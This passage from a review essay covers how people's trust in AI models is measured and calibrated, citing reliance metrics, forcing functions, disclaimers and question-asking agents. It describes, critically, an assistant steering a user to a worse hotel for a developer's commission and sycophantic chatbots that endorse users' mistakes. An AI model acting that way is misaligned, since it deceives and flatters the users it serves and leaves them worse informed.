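The replacement works less well for chatbots, and for them the dispute affects design. When Cheng's participants credited a model with integrity, they were expressing more than an expectation of reliability. If Ryan is right, no machine of the present kind can deserve that attitude, so designers should try to discourage it rather than calibrate it. If a machine can deserve something like it, calibration requires saying what would justify it.

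Arianna Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, argue that trust in an assistant has two parts, neither of which requires the machine to have feelings. Competence trust concerns whether the assistant can do what it is supposed to do, and alignment trust concerns whether it will act in line with the user's interests. Manzini and colleagues also ask whether users should trust developers, whose interests may differ from users' interests.

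A user's trust in an assistant can be misplaced because the assistant is incompetent or because it serves someone else's interests. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find her a hotel. It may choose badly because it misreads the reviews, or it may read them correctly and recommend a worse hotel because the developer earns a commission. Better reading skills would not solve the second problem and might make the steering harder to detect. In the second case, the user could reasonably feel betrayed, if not by the assistant then by the company that presented it as working for her.

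This reply keeps much of Ryan's position, since people remain responsible, and it is close to Lee and See's idea that a machine embodies its designers' intentions. It leaves open whether a person can trust the assistant itself in Baier's sense. A critic could say that alignment trust is only trust in the developer combined with reliance on the product.

Alignment with the user is also ambiguous, because what a user wants may differ from what is good for her. Someone who describes a quarrel to a chatbot may want to hear that she was right, but may be better off hearing that she should apologize. In Cheng's experiments, people gave higher marks for integrity to the model that told them what they wanted to hear, so their impression from the conversation was a poor guide to alignment. Manzini and colleagues also look for evidence beyond the conversation, in how developers design assistants, how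 they run their organizations, and what outside bodies can check. In the hotel example, an auditor might confirm that no commission affects the recommendations, which the user could not learn from any number of friendly exchanges with the assistant.

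## Measuring appropriate reliance and improving it

A change that makes people trust a machine more may leave them better or worse off. Cheng's participants, for example, gave higher trust ratings to a model that sided with them whether or not they were right. To judge whether a design helps, researchers need to know whether people follow the machine's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, which trust questionnaires don't measure.

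### Asking people how much they trust a machine

A common questionnaire is the scale that Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury published in 2000. People rate twelve statements about a system, such as that it is reliable or that they are wary of it. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) surveyed 96 studies that tried to match people's trust to a machine's ability, and 16 of them used this scale.

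A rating on such a scale has no correct value. If someone gives an average of 5 out of 7 to an aid that is right 80% of the time, nobody can say whether 5 is too high. Most studies in the survey therefore compared ratings of a more reliable machine with ratings of a less reliable one, and treated a higher rating for the better machine as calibration. Wischnewski and colleagues object that this shows only that people ranked the machines correctly. Suppose people rate trust from 0 to 100, and give 80 to a machine that is right 90% of the time and 75 to one that is right 60% of the time. They rank the machines correctly but undertrust the better one by 10 points and overtrust the worse one by 15.

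Some studies correlate trust with reliability instead. That uses more of the data, but the correlation can be perfect even if every rating is 20 points too high. *Quantifying Calibration* (Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues, 2025) proposes a game that would allow a more direct comparison of trust, reliance and capability. Players share a sorting job with a robot that can handle 20%, 50% or 80% of the pieces in time. They choose what share of the work to give it and regularly report how much they trust it.

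Researchers disagree about which questionnaire statements suit a machine that talks. Some borrow from research on trust between people and ask about competence, benevolence and integrity, while others ask about functionality, helpfulness and reliability. If people respond to a chatbot socially, a questionnaire that omits benevolence will miss part of what they are judging. But asking people whether a smart speaker is benevolent may suggest the idea to them. The two approaches also overlap, since two of Jian's twelve statements are that the system is deceptive and that it has integrity.

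In *Talking body*, Haresamudram, Torre and colleagues (2024) used both kinds of question. Participants watched a video of someone interacting with a machine, either a speaker or a humanoid robot, that had one of four voices ranging from less to more human. Their answers did not differ significantly between the two kinds of trust. Body and voice affected how human the machine seemed, but neither affected trust.

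Either questionnaire may do, but people who have only watched a video might not reveal a difference between them, because they have little to go on and may answer every question about trust from the same general impression. Moral and emotional items are worth including if they sometimes change when the others don't. The 2023 survey cites an experiment in which a machine's attempts to repair trust improved people's view of its benevolence and integrity but generally not of its ability. An average over all the items would have shown trust recovering and hidden that people still thought the machine was bad at its job. Few of the surveyed studies analysed such components separately, even when their questionnaires covered them.

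### Ratings and behaviour can disagree

*More Human-Likeness, More Trust?* (Kulms and Kopp, 2019) describes an experiment in which people received advice from a computer, a virtual character or a human partner as they worked together towards a joint goal. They reported more trust in the more human-like partners, but whether they took the advice depended only on how good it was.

In this experiment, people's behaviour was better calibrated than their ratings. With only a questionnaire, it would have seemed that human-likeness changes how people work with a machine. Wischnewski and colleagues describe a similar result, in which people saw a more human-like system as more benevolent but did not rely on it more.

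Behaviour is also an imperfect measure of trust. One study in the survey found that people relied on a system more when their workload increased. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two measures of how often people take a machine's advice. The agreement fraction is the share of all final decisions that match the advice. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the user changes her answer to the machine's. Neither accounts for whether the advice was right.

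### Decisions before and after advice

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, measure reliance by having people answer each question twice. The person answers alone, sees the machine's advice, and then gives a final answer. If the person's first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, there are eight possible outcomes. Schemmer and colleagues leave out the four in which the advice merely confirms the first answer, because nobody can tell from those whether the person relied on the machine or on herself. They calculate two rates from the other four:

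- **Relative AI reliance:** of the cases where the person was wrong and the advice right, the share in which she switched to the right answer.
- **Relative self-reliance:** of the cases where the person was right and the advice wrong, the share in which she kept her answer.

Suppose a user answers 100 yes-or-no questions, each before seeing a machine's advice. Her answer matches the advice on 70 of them, and both are right on 60 of those and wrong on 10. In 20 cases she is wrong and the advice is right, and she switches in 15, so her relative AI reliance is 75%. In the other 10 she is right and the advice is wrong, and she keeps her answer in 4, so her relative self-reliance is 40%.

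The table compares her with three other people who give the same first answers and get the same advice. All four keep their answers when the machine agrees.

| | Switches to right advice (of 20) | Rejects wrong advice (of 10) | Final answers that match the advice | Final answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user | 15 (75%) | 4 (40%) | 91 | 79 |
| Someone who recognizes good advice | 20 (100%) | 9 (90%) | 91 | 89 |
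| Someone who switches 70% of the time at random | 14 (70%) | 3 (30%) | 91 | 77 |
| Someone who always follows the advice | 20 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 100 | 80 |

The first three people agree with the machine equally often and might well rate it the same on a questionnaire, but one of them gets 12 more answers right than another.

The two rates have to be read together. Someone who switches whether or not the advice is right will have rates that add up to about 100%, such as 70% and 30%. The user's rates add up to 115%, so she has some ability to tell good advice from bad, but not much. She would have got one more answer right by always following the machine.

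Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate if the person and the machine together do better than either would alone. The user was right 70 times on her own, the machine 80 times, and the two together 79 times, so her reliance doesn't qualify. For He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), appropriate reliance means tending to rely on a system in the kinds of situation where it outperforms people, and not in those where it is inaccurate. Under both definitions, a user can rely appropriately and still follow some wrong advice. If a machine's errors are random, nobody can pick them out, so users can't be expected to reach 100% on both rates.

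#### Fake hotel reviews

Schemmer and colleagues tried the measure on 200 people, who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. A program advised all of them, and for half of the people it also highlighted the words that had influenced its classification. The program was right 86% of the time overall, but the researchers chose the reviews so that it was wrong on half of them.

| | Advice only | Advice with highlighted words |
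|---|---|---|
| Switched when wrong and the advice was right | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Held firm when right and the advice was wrong | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Trust in the program (1 to 7) | 4.45 | 4.40 |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

Highlighting made people more willing to take correct advice but did not significantly change how often they rejected wrong advice. Trust ratings hardly differed, so a questionnaire would not have shown the effect.

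People without highlighting switched in 29.6% of cases when the advice was right and in 28.1% when it was wrong, so they mostly stuck to their first answers. These similar rates don't support Schemmer and colleagues' reading of the 71.9% as a sign that this group could recognize wrong advice. People with highlighting switched in 38.9% and 30.5% of cases, which suggests some ability to tell right advice from wrong. The improvement is only borderline significant, though, and neither group did significantly better with the program than without it.

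### What the two rates leave out

Many studies use an older, simpler method that counts every accepted wrong answer as overreliance and every rejected right answer as underreliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on the subject. Ten used this method, ten used Schemmer's rates, and two looked at whether the machine's influence helped or harmed overall.

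The choice changes the results considerably. In the example, the machine was wrong 20 times and the user's final answer matched it in 16 of those cases, so her overreliance is 80% by the older method. But she had already made 10 of those 16 mistakes on her own. Schemmer's method counts only the 10 cases where she was right before seeing the wrong advice. She switched to the wrong answer in 6 of them, or 60%. Her underreliance is 6% by the older method (5 of the 80 cases where the machine was right) and 25% by Schemmer's (5 of the 20 where the machine was right and she was initially wrong). A reader who sees "overreliance fell by 10 points" needs to know which cases the researchers counted.

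Leaving out cases where the advice confirms a user's mistake is a problem for conversational systems. If a user tells a sycophantic chatbot what she thinks and it agrees, there is no disagreement to count. A chatbot that endorsed every mistake its users mentioned would do a lot of harm that neither rate would measure. Researchers can avoid this by fixing the advice in advance, but then they are not studying what the chatbot would have said to that user.

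The two-answer method may also make people more careful than usual. Twenty of the 22 experiments in the 2026 review used it, at least in part. Someone who has already committed to an answer has thought about the question, while chatbot users often ask because they have no answer yet. If the method does make people more careful, the experiments probably underestimate everyday overreliance.

Many answers also can't be sorted into right and wrong. For numerical estimates, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the weight of advice, which is how far people move towards the machine's figure. Someone who first guesses 40, sees advice of 60 and settles on 55 has moved 15 of the 20 points, a weight of 0.75. Like the switch fraction, this measure doesn't show whether the person should have moved. An essay or a plan has no single figure to measure against,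 and a user may rightly accept half of it.

### The record of attempts to improve calibration

Without help, people usually trust reliable machines more than unreliable ones, according to the 2023 survey. But in some of the studies it reviewed, people trusted unreliable machines too much and reliable ones too little. Attempts to correct this had mixed results. Updates on reliability and information about uncertainty often helped, though they sometimes made more work for the user.

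The survey mostly covers older kinds of machines. Its last search for papers was on November 22, 2022, about a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT. None of the 96 papers reported a field study, and only two were about medicine.

Raees and Papangelis's more recent review is no more encouraging. Seven of its studies reported a positive effect on appropriate reliance, five a negative effect and six no clear effect. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices rather than people with experience of the task or of AI, and seven used a simulated AI.

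#### Showing past performance

Telling people how good a machine is should help those whose expectations are wrong. In a study of self-driving vehicles by Khastgir and colleagues, described in the 2023 survey, people who learned what the vehicle could and couldn't do trusted it more, whether its capability was high or low. With the low-capability vehicle, they also had fewer accidents. They may have trusted that vehicle more because they knew when to take over, so their higher trust ratings don't necessarily indicate overtrust.

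An overall figure doesn't provide that knowledge. If the user in the example learned that the machine was right 80% of the time and she was right 70% of the time, she would do best to always follow it. She would gain one right answer but no longer catch any of its errors. A record broken down by topic could help her more. Suppose one topic accounted for 7 of the 10 cases where only the machine was wrong and 2 of the 20 where only she was wrong. If she kept her own answers on that topic and followed the machine elsewhere, she would get 85 right.

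The survey's studies found mixed results from giving users performance feedback after a task. Lu and Sarter found no effect on calibration, whether the feedback concerned the user's performance or the machine's, while three other studies found benefits. When Rechkemmer and colleagues gave people a false reliability figure for a system, people soon disregarded it in favour of what they saw. Users can correct a false figure this way only if they find out which answers were right, and chatbot users often don't.

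#### Training that includes failures

Users who practise only on cases the machine gets right can learn to operate it without learning when to doubt it. Letting them see it fail should help, and Wischnewski and colleagues cite one study in which a training phase improved calibration.

The order of the failures matters, however. Another study in the survey compared a machine that was right 80% of the time throughout with one that started out perfect and then dropped to 80%. People thought the second machine was less reliable, although by then the two were equally accurate. A training course that begins with flawless demonstrations and ends with a few dramatic errors may therefore leave people too suspicious. Adding extra failures so that trainees see enough of them has a similar risk. If half the practice cases are errors, trainees need to be told that the machine does better in normal use.

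Seeing failures also does little for people who can't recognize them later. The air traffic controllers in Masalonis's study knew when their tool was less reliable, but they didn't perform better overall. An experiment with 100 participants, reported by Schemmer, Bartos and colleagues (2023) in *Towards Effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, may help explain this. They argue that appropriate reliance depends on what people themselves learn as well as on a good picture of the machine. A radiologist who gets better at reading scans will catch more of a machine's errors even if she learns nothing new about the machine. Such training takes much longer than a briefing on the machine's typical errors.

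### Making people think before they see the advice

Doctors and pilots use checklists and deliberate pauses to interrupt snap judgements. Psychologists call these cognitive forcing functions. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them with AI advice and analysed data from 199 people. Participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in a pictured meal, then replace it with something that had fewer carbohydrates but a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions and correctly identified the highest-carbohydrate ingredient 75% of the time.

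Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, in some cases with a note on how confident the AI was. Others had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing them. The table combines the designs within each of these two types.

| | No AI | Advice at once | Advice after forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
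| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Both choices right, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| "The system was complex" (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Forcing reduced overreliance in the choice of ingredient from 64% to 48%. For the full decision, which also included the replacement, overreliance fell from 30% to 26%, which was not statistically significant. Even with forcing, people who got wrong advice did much worse than people who had no AI.

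Forcing didn't raise overall accuracy either, and the averages suggest why. If the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, people who saw its advice at once must have picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time when the AI was right, compared with about 67% for people in the forcing designs. So forcing raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 when the AI was right. Buçinca and colleagues didn't report a test of that loss, and rounding makes it imprecise, but some loss would be expected if people became more sceptical in general.

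If people always reacted this way, forcing would improve accuracy only with machines that are wrong more than about a fifth of the time. With a machine that was right 95% of the time, it would lower accuracy by nearly 4 points. Forcing could still be worthwhile if the machine's errors were more serious than the user's.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than waiting or clicking a button. With a chatbot, answering first would often be impractical. A user who had to summarize a contract before seeing the machine's summary would have done most of the work herself. Answering first makes more sense for a diagnosis or a yes-or-no judgement, where a first opinion takes seconds.

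#### What users thought of it

According to the paper's abstract, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The comparison between the two types of design is less clear. People found the forcing designs significantly more complex, but their ratings of trust (3.72 against 3.91 out of 5) and of wanting to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78) were only slightly lower, and neither difference was significant. They liked having no AI least.

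Higher trust was associated with more reliance on the AI's wrong ingredient choices, but not on its right ones. A developer who removed every obstacle that lowered trust ratings might therefore remove the checks that worked. But if people dislike a check enough, they will turn it off or use another product. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which applies such checks to AI-assisted writing, also warns that too much disruption can increase users' mental load and reduce their performance.

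Buçinca and colleagues checked whether forcing mainly helped people who enjoy hard thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of full decisions these people got right from 2% to 11%. For the other participants, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which was not significant. However, the two groups benefited about equally on the choice of ingredient alone, so the unequal benefit may apply only to harder decisions.

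### Disclaimers and plainer wording

A disclaimer such as "this assistant can make mistakes" requires almost no effort from users, but it is the same for every answer, so users can't tell from it which answers are wrong. At most it can make people more cautious in general.

Suppose a disclaimer makes the user in the example 20 percentage points less likely to switch, whether the advice is right or wrong. Her relative self-reliance rises from 40% to 60%, so she catches two more of the machine's errors, but her relative AI reliance falls from 75% to 55%, so she misses four more chances to correct her own. She ends up with 77 right answers instead of 79. Reducing switching uniformly like this helps only if the machine is wrong in more than half of the cases where the two disagree. A disclaimer would do more good if it prompted her to check the answer, because then she could find out which of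 them was right.

Warnings that appear only when needed are more promising. Okamura and Yamada, whose work the 2023 survey describes, built a system that showed a cue when a person relied on it while its accuracy was low or ignored it while its accuracy was high. People who got these cues did better than people who saw the system's performance all the time. But the system needs an estimate of its current accuracy, which is difficult to get for a chatbot answering open questions.

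Designers can also make a machine sound less human, for example by removing small talk and expressions of feeling. Wischnewski and colleagues call trust that comes from a human-like manner unwarranted, because the manner has no effect on reliability. Removing human-like features should therefore improve calibration with few drawbacks.

A plainer style might not change reliance much. Human-likeness affected trust ratings but not advice-taking in Kulms and Kopp's experiment, and it affected neither in *Talking body*. Dreyfuss and Raux's mathematics task provides better evidence for a plainer style, because more people found the best division of work when the AI seemed less human. A plain style may therefore help most when people have to work out what a machine is good at.

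Some human-like phrases are useful, too. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people were more accurate when the system hedged in the first person. A rule against the word "I" would have removed this hedging as well as the small talk.

### Agents that ask instead of advising

A more radical idea is a conversational agent that gives no advice. *Trust by Design* (Hassan, Aboromi and Unkelos-Shpigel, 2026) describes one such agent, CASELy, which helps students reflect on difficult situations at university. The student writes how she would respond to a situation, and CASELy points out strengths and areas for improvement in her answer. It then asks open questions based on what she wrote, one at a time.

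Three of the four participants in the pilot study answered questions, and they gave the experience an average score of 1.50. The fourth, the only one in the control group, answered no questions and gave it 0. This sample is too small to show that questions improve the experience, and the study didn't measure reliance.

The interviews also fit the theory less well than the paper claims. One student said that the bot tells you your thinking is correct whether or not it is. The paper lists this as evidence that CASELy does not flatter, but it sounds like sycophancy. Another student said that using the bot was like talking with someone real, which the paper counts as evidence that users recognize the system's boundaries.

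An agent that only asks questions gives users no advice to accept or reject, so Schemmer's two rates don't apply to it. It can't mislead anyone with wrong advice, though its choice of questions may still influence them. Users also lose whatever a machine's knowledge could add. The user in the example got 70 of 100 answers right alone and would have got 80 by following the machine, so questions would have to help her get 10 more right to do as well. That might happen in a subject she half knows, where a good question can remind her of something, but it is unlikely if she simply lacks a fact. Such an agent is better suited to helping people reflect on their feelings or a quarrel, since they already have most of the relevant information.

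### Whether calibration is the right aim

These measures and remedies all assume that the machine has some level of ability and that the person's job is to match their trust to it. Chiou and Lee (2023) challenge that assumption in *Trusting Automation*, although Lee himself helped introduce calibration to the field in his 2004 review with See.

Chiou and Lee argue that calibration research treats influence as running only from the machine to the person. As automation becomes more capable, people also influence it, and the two depend on each other, so the operator becomes what they call a "co-operator". In their view, the aim should be to support a continuing process of trusting, with automation that responds to people, rather than to maximize or even calibrate trust. They suggest that a machine's ability to respond and to resolve conflicting goals may matter more for design than its reliability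 and people's reliance on it. They also want researchers to study results for the whole system, such as cooperation and resilience.

Suppose a conversational assistant answers 60% of legal questions correctly on the first attempt, and 90% once the user tells it which country's law applies. A user who expects 60% and gives up on it is perfectly calibrated to its first answers but loses most of its value. The assistant could help her by asking which country she means. Schemmer's method would not detect this loss, because it allows her only to accept or reject the advice.

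People whose trust is well calibrated can also produce a bad result together. Every driver may be right to trust a navigation app to find the fastest route, yet the app may still cause a traffic jam by sending them all down the same street. Coordinating the app's advice across drivers might clear the jam, but calibrating their trust better would not.

The criticism is less convincing as a reason to give up calibration. Lee and See's idea of temporal specificity already allowed for trust that changes as the machine does, so the aim need not be static. Responsive machines also need a standard for deciding how to respond. Okamura and Yamada's system adapts to its users by comparing how much they rely on it with how accurate it is. Without that comparison, it could not tell whether to encourage people or warn them.

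A machine can also respond to the wrong things. The sycophantic models in the previous section were very responsive to what users believed and felt, and people found them pleasant. They would do well if we measured only how smoothly the interaction went. The user with the legal question may improve the assistant's answer by correcting it, but she still has to judge whether the new answer is better. If the assistant accepts her mistaken corrections as readily as her good ones, its answer may end up less legally accurate than when she started.
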